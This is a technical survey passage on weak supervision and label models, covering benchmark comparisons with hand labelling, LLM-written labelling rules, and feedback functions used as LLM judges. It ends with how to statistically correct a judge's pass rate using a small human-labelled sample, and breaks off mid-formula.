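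Mazzetto, Sam and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Aggregation of Dependent Weak Supervision Sources With Performance Guarantees*, prove that if only the labellers' error rates are known, no way of combining their votes can guarantee a lower error than the best single labeller's. They therefore also use the rate at which each pair of labellers disagrees, which can be measured without human labels. A linear program uses the error and disagreement rates to find the largest error that a majority vote could have. Their method searches for the group of labellers whose majority vote has the lowest worst-case error.

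In the running example, the error rates are 10%, 20% and 30%. If these are known exactly, the worst-case error of a majority vote is:

| Labellers 2 and 3 | Worst-case error of the majority | Actual error of the majority | Error of labeller 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 11% | 9.8% | 10% |
| Shared errors | 17% | 14.6% | 10% |

The method would select labeller 1 alone in both cases. This is 0.2 points worse than the alternative when the errors are independent and 4.6 points better when they are not.

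Mazzetto and colleagues tested their methods on 45 image classification tasks. Where the labellers were accurate, the methods beat an earlier adversarial method by an average of 3 percentage points. Where the labellers were inaccurate, they beat a version of Dawid and Skene's model that also used human labels by an average of 15 points. The methods matched the best alternative on each kind of task, which is useful because users rarely know in advance whether their labellers are accurate.

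That approach works only for two classes, because it relies on one of two disagreeing labellers being right. *Adversarial Multiclass Learning under Weak Supervision with Performance Guarantees* (Mazzetto, Cousins and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to more classes. Human labels give a range for each labeller's average loss. A labelling of the unlabelled items is feasible if it keeps every labeller's loss within its range, and with high probability the true labelling is feasible. Training alternates between finding the feasible labelling on which the classifier does worst and improving the classifier on that labelling. For convex losses, this provably gets as close as desired to the lowest worst-case loss. How well the classifier does on new items depends on how much the feasible labellings can differ from one another, so labellers that rule out more of them give a better guarantee. The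 labellers can also predict something related to the class, such as whether an animal has stripes when the task is to name its species.

### Error limits for rules that abstain

Labelling functions usually abstain on most items, so a method also has to label items that get no votes. In *Learning from Weak Labelers as Constraints*, Agrawal, Pukdee and colleagues (2025) apply limits on the labellers' error rates directly to the end model. They look for the simplest classifier that disagrees with each labeller on no more than a set share of its votes. For example, if a labeller is wrong on at most 20% of its votes, the classifier should contradict it on at most 20% of them.

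To find such a classifier, they repeat two steps:

1. Take the classifier's current probabilities. Where these contradict a labeller too often, raise the probability of the labels that it voted for, by roughly enough to meet the limit.
2. Train the classifier on the adjusted probabilities.

One of their theorems shows why conflicts between labellers are useful. Suppose two rules each vote on 60% of items, one always +1 and the other always −1. Together they cover every item, so they conflict on 20% of them. If each rule is wrong on at most 20% of its votes, adding the two error limits guarantees only that the classifier is wrong on at most 48% of items. But on each conflict, one of the rules must be wrong, which uses up most of the errors they are allowed. Taking this into account lowers the bound to 28%.

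On eight text datasets from WRENCH, with 100 human labels each, the method labelled 70.5% of test items correctly on average. Snorkel's label model averaged 59.9%. A single limit for all the labellers, tuned on the same 100 labels, gave 66.5%. Setting the limits from the full labelled training set instead of 100 labels raised the average only to 71.8%, so rough error rates seem to be enough for this method. Agrawal and colleagues leave out the large safety allowance that a strict guarantee needs, which probably helps in practice.

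Arachie and Huang (2021), in *Constrained labeling for weakly supervised learning*, use no labelled data. They train on a random labelling that satisfies the constraints and prove that, under certain conditions, its worst-case error falls as the number of independent constraints grows. An exact copy of a labeller adds no independent constraint, so it does not lower the bound.

### Training the rules and the classifier together

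Another way to use a few human labels is to train the label model and the end model together. SPEAR, one of the semi-supervised systems in Zhang and colleagues' survey, minimises a sum of several losses. Some fit the end model to the human labels, and the label model to both those labels and the labelling functions' votes. Others encourage the two models to agree on unlabelled items, and the end model to make confident predictions on them. The human labels therefore train the end model directly and also help estimate how accurate the labelling functions are.

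*Learning to Robustly Aggregate Labeling Functions for Semi-supervised Data Programming* (Maheshwari, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2022) presents WISDOM, a system that adds a weight between 0 and 1 for each rule. WISDOM uses Snuba's method to generate rules from the labelled set, and these rules are often crude. In a question-classification task, one rule labels questions containing "how" as asking for a description, and another labels questions containing "how long" as asking for a number. Both rules apply to "How long does a dog sleep?", but the first gives the wrong label, and WISDOM learns to give that rule less weight.

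WISDOM trains on half of the labelled items and uses the other half to set the weights. It looks for the weights that would make the trained classifier do best on the second half. Finding the exact optimum is intractable, so it alternates single steps of gradient descent on the weights and the models. This gives no worst-case guarantee like those of the adversarial methods, but it did well on two tasks:

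| Method | Spam in YouTube comments (110 labels) | Type of question (546 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the human labels alone | 86.0 | 58.3 |
| Snuba | 57.2 | 50.5 |
| SPEAR with generated rules | 83.1 | 59.0 |
| WISDOM with generated rules | 90.4 | 60.1 |
| SPEAR with rules written by people | 94.1 | 63.3 |

Snuba uses the human labels to create rules but not to train the final classifier, and it did much worse than a classifier trained on those labels alone. Weighting the rules added 7.3 points on the spam task but only 1.1 on the question task. Human-written rules were three to four points better than the generated ones, even without learned weights. WISDOM may overrate some of its rules because it generates them from all the labelled items, including the half it later uses to set their weights.

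## Does weak supervision beat a majority vote, or training on the human labels?

Weak supervision beats training on the human labels when those labels are very few or some classes are rare. With common classes and a pretrained end model, 10 to 50 human labels per class are often enough to match it. Early results favoured weak supervision more, probably because end models then learned much less from each human label. A plain majority vote over the same labelling functions often does about as well as the label model.

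### The Snorkel evaluation

For the 2017 Snorkel paper, Ratner and colleagues ran a workshop for biomedical researchers. All of them could program in Python, but over half had never worked on text mining. They spent a seven-hour day learning to use Snorkel, including 2.5 hours writing rules to find married couples in news articles. For comparison, Ratner and colleagues trained models on sets of about 2,500 crowd workers' labels, the number one person could produce in seven hours at ten seconds each.

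| F1 | Rules written in a day | Seven hours of hand labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 30.4 | 20.9 |
| Best | 48.7 | 29.5 |
| Worst | 12.0 | 11.7 |

Eight of the 14 people who wrote rules ended up with models that matched or beat those trained on hand labels. The gap between the best and worst rule writers was far larger than the average gain, so the result depends heavily on who writes the rules.

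Ratner and colleagues also compared rules written by the Snorkel team and its collaborators with large hand-labelled training sets, which had taken weeks or months to assemble. The scores below are all for end models:

| Task and measure | Unweighted votes | Label model | Hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical–disease relations, F1 | 42.0 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Spouses in news articles, F1 | 52.8 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
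| Abnormal lung X-rays, ROC-AUC | 67.0 | 72.0 | 76.2 |
| Sentiment of tweets, accuracy | 62.5 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
| Chemical reactions, F1 | 48.6 | 54.1 | – |
| Pain in health records, F1 | 80.9 | 81.4 | – |

Snorkel came within about four points of hand labelling on all four tasks where the two were compared. Its label model also beat an unweighted average of the votes on all six tasks, by a mean of 3.1 points.

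### When do weights matter?

A weighted vote can beat a majority vote only where rules disagree. How often they disagree depends partly on the average number of votes per item, which Ratner and colleagues call label density. When density is low, disagreements are rare. Ratner and colleagues' upper bound on the gain from weighting shrinks with the square of the density, so halving the votes per item cuts the bound to about a quarter.

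When density is high, a majority vote is close to perfect if the rules beat chance on average and make independent errors. If each vote is right 75% of the time, a majority of three is right 84% of the time and a majority of 25 is right 99.7% of the time. Weights help most at medium density, when many items have a few conflicting votes. Even then, they change the outcome only if the accuracies differ enough. For the labellers that are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, the best weights choose the same label as a majority vote on every item.

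| Task | Votes per item | Gain in label accuracy over a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | 2.3 | 7.0 points |
| Chemical–disease relations | 1.8 | 4.9 points |
| Spouses | 1.4 | 4.4 points |
| Health records | 1.2 | 2.8 points |
| Chemical reactions | 1.2 | 0.1 points |

These gains are somewhat inflated because Ratner and colleagues count every tied majority vote as wrong. With so few votes per item, many conflicts are one against one, and a coin flip would get half of those right.

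The last two tasks have the same density but very different gains, because density does not show how often votes conflict. Snorkel therefore uses the votes for and against each item to calculate the most a weighted vote could gain over a majority vote, assuming that every rule is between 62% and 82% accurate. If that gain is too small, it uses a majority vote instead of the label model, as it did for chemical reactions.

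That may have been a mistake for the end model, which scored 5.5 F1 points higher with the label model on this task. Only 4.1% of the items are positive, so a tiny change in accuracy can cause a large change in F1. The label model's probabilities also let the end model give less weight to doubtful labels, which was probably the main benefit in the 2016 data programming experiments too.

### No label model wins consistently

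In WRENCH, Zhang and colleagues compared 83 methods on 14 classification datasets. FlyingSquid was part of the best method on four datasets, and data programming and MeTaL on three each. A majority vote, a weighted majority vote, Dawid and Skene's model, and a neural network that trains the label model and end model together each came first on one dataset. MeTaL and the majority vote performed best on average across the datasets.

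A label model can also do much worse than a majority vote. On eight tasks that involve finding names and other phrases in text, a majority vote averaged 64.4 F1, while the label model FlyingSquid averaged only 38.6. The best label model, which also used the text itself, reached 66.3.

To see why the methods differ, Zhang and colleagues generated rules with chosen properties for two of the text datasets. All the label models did about equally well with the most accurate rules. Data programming, MeTaL and FlyingSquid did clearly better than the older methods when rules shared errors or varied in accuracy between kinds of text.

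Better ways of combining votes could not make up for poor rules. The best method scored only 1.7 points below training on a fully hand-labelled set for Yelp reviews, but 14 points below it for classifying questions and 28 for relations between chemicals and proteins. These figures understate the gaps, because they use whichever of 83 methods scored highest on the test set.

WRENCH's classification datasets also come with labelled validation sets of 120 to 12,000 items, which researchers use to tune their methods. A developer with those labels could train a classifier on them instead.

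### Training on the labels instead

Roberts, Li and colleagues (2022), in *AutoWS-Bench-101*, tested this choice with 100 labelled items from each of ten datasets, which included images, text, heart recordings and malware. They used the labels to run three systems that create labelling functions automatically, including Snuba, and to train a simple classifier, logistic regression.

With the best input features for each method, logistic regression was more accurate than the automatic rules on seven of the ten datasets. On YouTube comments, it was 89% accurate, compared with 78% for the best rules. On a set of everyday photographs, the rules were more accurate, by 79% to 69%, using features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Snuba was no better at recognising handwritten digits with 1,000 labels than with 100, so a shortage of labels was not limiting its accuracy.

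Rules written by people are often better than automatic ones, so they are a harder test for the simple classifier. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) compared five methods for training on the labels from such rules, using eight WRENCH datasets. Every method used the same end model, RoBERTa, a language model already trained on about 100 billion words.

The weak supervision methods used human labels for validation, including deciding when to stop training, but did not train on them in the usual way. Without human labels for validation, none did much better than the rules' own labels. When training stops matters because RoBERTa first learns general patterns that make it more accurate than the rules, then gradually learns the rules' mistakes too.

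Zhu and colleagues then trained RoBERTa directly on the validation labels. They compared the results with COSINE, one of the strongest weak supervision methods:

- For most text classification tasks, COSINE was better with fewer than five labels per class, and direct training was usually better from about ten.
- For finding relations in text, direct training caught up at 10 to 20 labels per class.
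- For recognising names, direct training needed 50 labelled sentences on one dataset and 400 on the other. Those 400 were only 0.3% of the number of sentences that COSINE trained on.

Labelling ten examples per class for a two-class task would take about three minutes at the Snorkel workshop's rate of ten seconds per label. Yet in that workshop, rules beat 2,500 hand labels on average. The main reason for the difference is probably the end model. Snorkel's text classifiers were LSTMs, which had to learn much more from the task's own examples than RoBERTa does. The spouse task was also harder to learn from labels on randomly chosen items, because only 8.3% of its items were positive.

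Developers can also use both sources by training a model on the rules' labels first and then on the human ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, repeated these experiments and got similar results. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. "Rules" means training on the rules' labels and using the human labels only to decide when to stop.

| Task | Labels only, 5 per class | Rules, 5 per class | Both, 5 per class | Labels only, 50 per class | Rules, 50 per class | Both, 50 per class |
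|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 76.9 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 87.5 | 85.9 | 87.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 76.7 | 84.3 | 91.5 | 94.7 | 86.8 | 94.3 |
| Film reviews | 63.0 | 81.9 | 79.4 | 86.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| Types of question | 60.3 | 66.2 | 81.5 | 91.1 | 67.8 | 91.0 |
| Chemical–protein relations | 42.0 | 51.8 | 57.3 | 70.7 | 58.3 | 73.7 |

With five labels per class, training on both sources averaged 78%, compared with 64% for training on the labels alone. With 50 labels per class, the averages were 87% and 86%. In Zhu and colleagues' own experiments, adding rules to 50 labels per class gained less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

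Zhu and colleagues also found that the second round of training worked best when the rules were wrong on about half of the human-labelled items, and helped much less when they were right on more than 70%. Labels that agree with the rules add little information and may reinforce the model's existing mistakes.

### Do rules help more on harder tasks?

*Stronger Than You Think* also argues that these benchmarks make weak supervision look worse than it is. They mostly have few classes of similar size and need no specialist knowledge. Zhang and colleagues chose five tasks meant to be closer to real use, and counted how many human labels a model trained only on those labels needed to match the better of rules alone or rules and labels together.

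On four of six older datasets, labels alone caught up with fewer than 200 labels. On two of the new tasks it took more than 1,000, and for unfair contract terms they never caught up within the 200 labels available. The first number in each pair below is the score from labels alone, and the second is the score from rules and labels together:

| Task | With fewer labels | With more labels |
|---|---|---|
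| Banking queries, 77 classes | 57.1 and 75.2 (250 labels) | 84.9 and 86.5 (1,000 labels) |
| Amazon product categories, 31 classes | 66.0 and 68.5 (363 labels) | 79.0 and 79.2 (5,805 labels) |
| Voice assistant requests, 18 classes | 75.3 and 81.1 (127 labels) | 88.3 and 88.2 (1,016 labels) |
| Chemical–protein relations, 10 classes | 50.4 and 62.5 (100 labels) | 77.3 and 77.8 (803 labels) |
| Unfair contract terms, 9 classes | 16.5 and 34.5 (50 labels) | 34.7 and 58.2 (200 labels) |

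The contract scores are macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight, and the others are accuracies.

Even when the crossing point comes late, the advantage before it can be very small. On the Amazon task, rules still helped with over 5,000 labels, but from about 1,450 labels onwards they added less than a point. The number of classes also matters, since a thousand labels spread across 77 kinds of banking query is only about 13 per class.

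These counts leave out the 250 labelled examples used to write the banking rules. Rules plus 250 training labels reached 75.2%, the same as 500 labels without rules. The rules therefore save no labels if the examples used to write them are then thrown away, so developers should train on those examples as well.

The case for weak supervision is much stronger on the contract task. A law graduate student wrote the rules after looking at only 24 labelled sentences. Over 90% of sentences belong to one class, so 200 random labels contain fewer than 20 examples of all the other classes combined. A rule can find rare wording throughout the collection without anyone reading every sentence.

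Better rules also raise the crossing point. For chemical–protein relations, Zhang and colleagues fixed rules that matched "not" inside "notable", removed one that was too general, and made others check how far apart the two names were. Accuracy on the items with votes rose from 55% to 63%, and the crossing point for F1 rose from about 800 labels to 1,600.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to which rules to keep. In *WeShap*, Guan and Koudas (2024) give an example with two rules that are over 90% accurate and a third that is right only about half the time. Removing the third makes the end model worse, because that rule votes on items near the boundary between the classes. They score each rule by its Shapley value, which is the average change in the end model's accuracy when the rule is added, over every possible order of adding the rules. The exact calculation is normally too slow, but they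 make it fast by using a majority vote and a simple end model that copies the labels of the most similar training items. Revising sets of rules with these scores produced end models that were, on average, 5.0 points more accurate than those from earlier revision methods.

Developers can also save work by reusing rules. Zhang and colleagues machine-translated Chinese and Japanese voice requests into English and applied their existing English rules. Training on human labels alone took over 1,000 examples in each language to do as well.

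Most of these gains came from a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues compared label models on three tasks, and none clearly beat a majority vote. For contract terms with 200 labels, a majority vote scored 58.2, Dawid and Skene's model 57.2 and Snorkel 55.7. FlyingSquid scored 35.2, almost the same as the score without rules.

### What language models changed

Researchers first used language models in weak supervision as another source of votes. In *Language Models in the Loop*, Smith, Fries and colleagues wrote each labelling function as a question for the model, with a fixed rule for turning the answer into a vote or an abstention. One question for detecting spam was "Does the following comment ask the reader to do something?" A "yes" counted as a vote for spam, and any other answer as an abstention.

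Questions can catch wording that a keyword rule misses. A rule that searched comments for variations of "check out" found 45% of the spam and flagged no legitimate comments. The same rule written as a question found 58%, including "Please look at my channel", but 24% of the comments it flagged were not spam.

The table compares three ways of labelling the training data for RoBERTa. The language model in the last two columns was T0++, which has 11 billion parameters.

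| Task and measure | Rules in code | One direct question | Several questions as labelling functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube spam, accuracy | 94.9 | 58.7 | 92.0 |
| Text message spam, F1 | 92.4 | 83.2 | 91.8 |
| Spouses, F1 | 37.9 | 41.5 | 62.9 |

Splitting the task into several questions helped T0++ a lot, but it gave worse results in four of nine comparisons with three cheap versions of GPT-3. It also takes many more queries, since asking all 73 questions about all 4,571 text messages takes about 334,000, compared with 4,571 for one direct question.

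These 2022 models struggled to answer the direct question, but later ones are much better at it. According to *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT's labels were as good as crowd workers' or better on several tasks. Crowd workers are not specialists, though, and *DALL* (2026) cites experiments in which small models overtook GPT-3.5 after training on just a few expert labels. In those experiments, software chose which items the experts should label.

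A language model can also write rules in code, which then cost almost nothing to run. *ScriptoriumWS* reports promising results for such rules against human-written ones on WRENCH. For *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4o labelled examples from four tasks, had it write keyword rules, and compared these with rules written by people. Each cell gives joint coverage, then accuracy on the covered items:

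| Task | Rules written by people | Rules written by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon product categories | 63%, 70% | 99%, 26% |
| Banking queries | 58%, 81% | 98%, 62% |
| Chemical–protein relations | 82%, 70% | 96%, 56% |
| Unfair contract terms | 100%, 91% | 91%, 15% |

GPT-4o's rules covered more items on three tasks but were less accurate on all four. Always choosing the most common class would score over 90% on contract terms, so the 91% there is less impressive than it looks. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label 250 test items from each task directly, it did well on Amazon products but poorly on contract terms and chemical–protein relations. They suspect it had seen the Amazon reviews in training.

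GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its failures are weak evidence about current models. More recently, researchers have still been trying to make automatically generated rules less brittle and repetitive. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) introduces EXPONA, a system that looks for varied, reliable rules.

Other developers have dropped the label model. *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one model proposes phrases that might name a dataset, and a stronger language model accepts or rejects each one in context. People still label a separate set for the final evaluation.

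### Which method should a developer choose?

When the classes are common and the end model is pretrained, hand labelling is the best place to start. Labelling 10 to 50 examples per class takes little time if anyone can judge them, and those labels also show whether adding rules would help.

Rules become worthwhile when examples are hard to find or labels need a specialist. Finding 50 examples of a class that makes up 1% of items takes about 5,000 random labels, or 14 hours at ten seconds each. A specialist reading contracts would need much longer. Rules also help when the categories keep changing or the same task comes up in several languages. In all these cases, training on the rules' labels and then on the human labels is usually better than using the human labels only for validation.

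A majority vote is a sensible default for combining the rules. A label model is worth trying when votes often conflict and some rules are much more accurate than others, but it should have to beat the majority vote on human labels held out from training.

Having a language model label every item is simplest when its labels closely match those of specialists on a random sample and the developer can afford a query per item. For millions of items, a developer can have the language model label a few thousand and train a smaller classifier on those.

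## What do feedback functions borrow from labelling functions?

A feedback function is a program that takes text generated by an AI application, and some metadata, and returns a score for the text's quality. The term comes from *What's Missing to Evaluate Foundation Models at Scale*, a 2023 article by TruEra, a company that made software for monitoring machine-learning models. TruEra wanted a score for every answer an application gives, but users rate only a few. The article calls feedback functions "analogous to labeling functions". People first work out how the feedback relates to the text, and a program then applies that relation to the rest of the text.

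TruEra built the idea into TruLens, an open-source evaluation tool. Snowflake, a data company, announced in May 2024 that it would buy TruEra, and Snowflake now maintains TruLens. In April 2026, version 2.7 replaced the "Feedback" class with "Metric", a change that TruLens (2026) describes as having no effect on behaviour. TruLens' current guide, *Evaluation using Feedback Functions*, still compares feedback functions to labelling functions.

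### TruEra's examples

For question answering, people mark a set of answers as right or wrong, and a classifier trained on those marks scores new answers. TruEra suggests the same procedure for toxicity. For search, people label which documents are relevant to a query, and a feedback function rates the relevance of the rest. These are examples of ordinary supervised learning, in which a model trained on human labels extends them to new cases.

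Another example is much closer to a labelling function. A sentiment classifier classifies users' messages to a chatbot, and an unhappy message counts as a sign of poor answers. This is a rule of thumb, like the keyword rules in weak supervision, and it can make systematic errors. For example, a customer whose parcel is late may write angry messages however good the answers are.

A feedback function can also be a prompt for a language model. TruEra had GPT-3.5 grade three older OpenAI models' answers to a question about detecting hallucinations, false statements that a language model makes up. One of the three replied that the model might have a mental disorder. GPT-3.5 preferred the only sensible answer, but that is weak evidence of how well it would judge a close case.

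### Scale, meaning and accuracy

TruLens' *Feedback Functions*, another page of the documentation, compares evaluation methods by how well they scale and how meaningful their results are:

| Method | Scale | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Grading by domain experts | Low | Deep understanding of the application |
| Ratings from users, such as thumbs up or down | Slightly higher, but still costly | Varies from user to user |
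| Word-overlap measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE | Extremely high | Often too superficial |
| Medium-sized language models, such as BERT | High | Nuanced, but some need further training |
| Large language models | Can be expensive | Flexible, and can explain their scores |

Neither axis measures accuracy. A language model can give a detailed explanation for a wrong score. Later tests by the software's own developers only partly support the claim, on the same page, that such models agree with people "at a very high rate". Snowflake's *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for the RAG Triad Metrics* compared three TruLens judges, all running on GPT-4o, with existing labels. Cohen's kappa, in the last column, measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

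| What the judge checks | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the sources support a claim | 78% | 85% | 0.54 |
| Whether a retrieved passage is relevant | 51% | 87% | 0.48 |
| Whether an answer is relevant to the question | 99% | 66% | 0.61 |

About half of the passages the second judge passed were irrelevant according to the human labels. The 99% in the last row comes from an easy test, because the "bad" answers were correct answers to other questions. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might do better with the same prompts.

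According to its documentation, TruLens can calculate the gap between a judge's score and a human one, along with precision, recall, kappa and several measures of calibration. A newer tool, AlignmentReport, also lists the judge's worst mistakes and, according to the TruLens reference page, can count errors at several pass marks. The developer has to supply the human labels for all these comparisons.

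Those labels also have to measure the same thing as the judge. TruLens' *Choosing an OpenAI Judge Model for Your RAG Evals* compares three models on sample questions from seven industries. It gives a polite refusal to offer investment advice an answer-relevance label of 1, the full score. But Snowflake's published answer-relevance prompt tells the judge to score refusals 0. Unless the developers have since changed the prompt, a judge that follows it will look inaccurate on these examples.

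### What the analogy leaves out

Both kinds of function turn a person's judgement into a program that can run on a whole collection. Much of what makes data programming work is missing from TruEra's proposal:

| | Data programming | Feedback functions as first proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Input | An unlabelled item | Generated text and metadata |
| Output | A vote or an abstention | A score, usually for every item |
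| Functions per question | Several that overlap | Often one |
| Accuracy | A label model estimates it from the votes | No estimate |
| Shared errors | The label model can include them | No estimate |
| Result | A trained classifier | A reported score or an alert |

TruEra suggests that a suite of cheap functions may be more useful than one expensive one. This resembles weak supervision, except that the functions in a suite usually measure different things. An answer can be relevant to the question but unsupported by the sources, so agreement between a relevance judge and a support judge does not show how accurate either one is.

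TruLens now has a "jury" that puts one question to several judges. It can combine their answers by mean, median or majority vote, or with weights that the developer supplies. The guide, *LLM Jury*, suggests basing the weights on each judge's performance on earlier benchmarks. Unlike a label model, the software doesn't learn the weights from the votes.

The jury also ignores a judge whose reply contains no readable score. This has the same effect as an abstention, but the cause is a technical failure rather than a lack of opinion. A language model that must give a score from 0 to 3 will usually give one even for an answer it cannot assess, and that guess looks the same as a score based on a real assessment.

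*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, 2024) also uses human judgement, but at a different stage. Its system, EvalGen, proposes several programs and prompts to check each quality a developer cares about. The developer grades a sample of outputs, and EvalGen selects the candidates that best match those grades. Some of the developers' criteria seemed to depend on which outputs they had seen, so the relation that TruEra wants people to work out first may keep changing as they read more outputs.

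### Scores instead of votes

Label models can be extended to scores. *Data Programming Using Continuous and Quality-Guided Labeling Functions* (Chatterjee, Ramakrishnan and Sarawagi, 2020) starts from the observation that experts can often name a number that tends to be higher when a given label is right, but find it hard to choose a cut-off. For example, an ordinary rule for finding married couples looks for words from a list, such as "married", near two names. The continuous version measures how close the nearby words are in meaning to those on the list, so it also picks up "wed", which isn't listed.

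Their system, CAGE, lets each function either abstain or support one class with a score s between 0 and 1. The user guesses q, the function's average score when that class is correct. CAGE assumes that scores follow a beta distribution with mean q when the class is correct and 1 − q when it is wrong. With the same spread in both cases, the score multiplies the odds in favour of the class by

(s / (1 − s))^((2q − 1)g),

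where g, which CAGE learns from the unlabelled data, is larger when scores cluster tightly around their mean. For q = 0.85 and g = 2, a score of 0.9 multiplies the odds by about 22 and a score of 0.6 by only 1.8. A score of 0.5 leaves them unchanged, and anything lower counts against the class.

CAGE also uses a guess of how often each function is right. Without these guesses, the F1 scores swung unpredictably during training, and there were no human labels to show when to stop. The guesses can be crude, since Chatterjee and colleagues used 0.9 for every function. The table gives the F1 of the combined labels, in per cent, on the four tasks where they compared both kinds of function:

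| Task | Majority vote | Snorkel | CAGE with votes | CAGE with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouses in news articles | 17 | 41 | 50 | 58 |
| Spam text messages | 23 | 34 | 45 | 54 |
| Ionosphere, a standard two-class dataset | 79 | 70 | 82 | 97 |
| Iris, a standard three-class dataset | 84 | 87 | 87 | 87 |

Scores helped on three of the four. The large gain on Ionosphere is less relevant to unlabelled data, because the functions there measured how close an item was to averages of labelled examples.

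Agreement between scores can also replace human labels, up to a point. *Universalizing Weak Supervision* (2021) extends the three-labeller method to continuous values and rankings. On film data, a model trained on the combined values did about as well as one trained on half of the true labels. To see how this works, suppose that judge j's score is

cⱼ + bⱼQ + random error,

where Q is the true quality, bⱼ is how strongly the judge responds to it and cⱼ is a fixed amount that the judge adds to every score. If the errors are independent, the covariance of two judges' scores is b₁b₂ × Var(Q). Three judges are then enough to solve for the b's, up to a common scale, just as three labellers were enough to solve for the a's.

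The constants cⱼ have disappeared because adding 0.2 to all of a judge's scores doesn't change the covariances. The judges' average scores show that one judge is more generous than another, but not which of them is right. If all the judges are too generous by the same amount, we can't detect it from their scores. This matters little for ranking answers but a lot for reporting how good they are.

### Noise in training and error in a measurement

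The biggest difference between the two kinds of function is what happens to their mistakes. Take a judge that passes every good answer and 30% of bad ones. If 60% of a chatbot's answers are good, the judge will report a pass rate of

0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 72%.

Grading more answers does not help. With 10,000 answers, the 95% interval is about 71% to 73%, which looks precise but excludes the true figure.

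Suppose the same judge labels training data and its mistakes are random, so no kind of bad answer fools it more often than another. About 70% of the training examples of each kind of bad answer will have the right label. A classifier with enough examples can learn to fail every kind, even though 12% of its training labels are wrong. In general, if an answer's text gives it a probability η of being good, the judge passes it with probability 0.3 + 0.7η. This exceeds one half when η is above 29%, so the classifier will wrongly pass answers with η between 29% and 50%, but it will get the clear cases right.

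An end model can't remove mistakes that follow a pattern. If the 30% are all the bad answers written in a confident tone, the end model will learn to pass confident answers. In an evaluation, both kinds of mistake raise the reported number by the same 12 points.

Running the judge several times can separate errors that vary between runs from errors that repeat. The TruLens documentation cites a study in which judges' verdicts on identical inputs flipped 13.6% of the time on average. If each bad answer has a 30% chance of passing on every run, the majority verdict of 11 runs will pass only about 8% of them, and the reported rate will fall from 72% to 63%. If the same bad answers pass every time, the rate will stay at 72%.

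Mistakes in opposite directions can also cancel out. A judge that passes 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones will give this chatbot the correct score of 60%, although 24% of the judge's verdicts are wrong. If the developer then improves the chatbot until 90% of its answers are good, the score will rise by only 15 points, to 75%, which is half the real gain.

A judge ranks two chatbots in the right order if it beats chance and makes mistakes at the same rates on both. It can rank them wrongly if one chatbot's bad answers are more persuasive. Suppose 60% of chatbot A's answers and 70% of chatbot B's are good, and the judge passes every good answer. If it also passes half of A's bad answers but only 30% of B's, it will pass 80% of A's answers overall and 79% of B's.

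A judge could realistically pass 30% of bad answers. The precision, recall and kappa of Snowflake's relevance judge imply that it passed roughly that share of irrelevant passages. Other judges are far more lenient. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models checked feedback that models had written on 366 faulty programs. Most of the 14 passed over 96% of the good feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the bad. If a judge passed 96% of good answers and caught 25% of bad ones, the chatbot with 60% good answers would score about 88%.

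Improving a judge's scores can make its pass rate worse. In TruLens' *From Judge Scores to Evidence* (2026), a Gemini model rated how well summaries covered the important content of news articles. A revised prompt told it to award separate points for the main event, supporting context and focus. On 24 summaries not used in the revision, the average gap between the judge's scores and the experts' fell from 0.127 to 0.103 on a scale from 0 to 1.

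With a pass mark of 0.5, both versions passed all 13 good summaries, but the old one passed two of the 11 bad summaries and the new one passed four. This raised the reported pass rate from 62.5% to 70.8%, further from the experts' 54.2%. Eleven bad summaries are too few to show that the new prompt is more lenient, since the Wilson intervals for the share of bad summaries that pass are 5% to 48% for the old prompt and 15% to 65% for the new one. They are also too few to correct the pass rate precisely, because the correction depends on that share.

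## How can a small human sample correct a judge's score?

A developer who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can use its pass rate to estimate the true share of good outputs. Both numbers have to come from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that people and the judge have both labelled. If the set is small and the judge is mediocre, the corrected score can be less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone.

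### Working backwards from the pass rate

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and 60% of a chatbot's answers are good. Out of 100 answers, the judge passes 54 of the 60 good ones and 12 of the 40 bad ones, so the chatbot scores 66%.

In symbols, let π be the true share of good outputs, s the sensitivity, t the specificity and r the judge's pass rate. Then

r = sπ + (1 − t)(1 − π) = (1 − t) + (s + t − 1)π,

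and solving for π gives

π = (r + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

Here that is (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.60 = 60%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges.

The divisor, s + t − 1, is called Youden's J. The judge's scores shrink real differences by the same factor, so with J = 0.6 a true gap of 10 points appears as 6 points. This judge overrates any system whose true share is below 75% and underrates any system whose true share is above it. If J is zero, the judge passes good and bad outputs equally often, and no correction can recover the true share from its verdicts.

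The same method works for scales with more than two grades, using the judge's full confusion matrix. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 paper reviews on a six-point scale, with a judge that avoided the extreme grades. It gave 312 papers a "weak accept" when the true number was 250, and a correction based on 200 labelled reviews brought the estimate down to 265. Each extra grade means more error rates to estimate, so rare grades need more labels or have to be merged with neighbouring grades.

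### How precise is the corrected score?

Three quantities in the formula come from samples: the pass rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. With N judged outputs, and a calibration set of m₁ good and m₀ bad outputs, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

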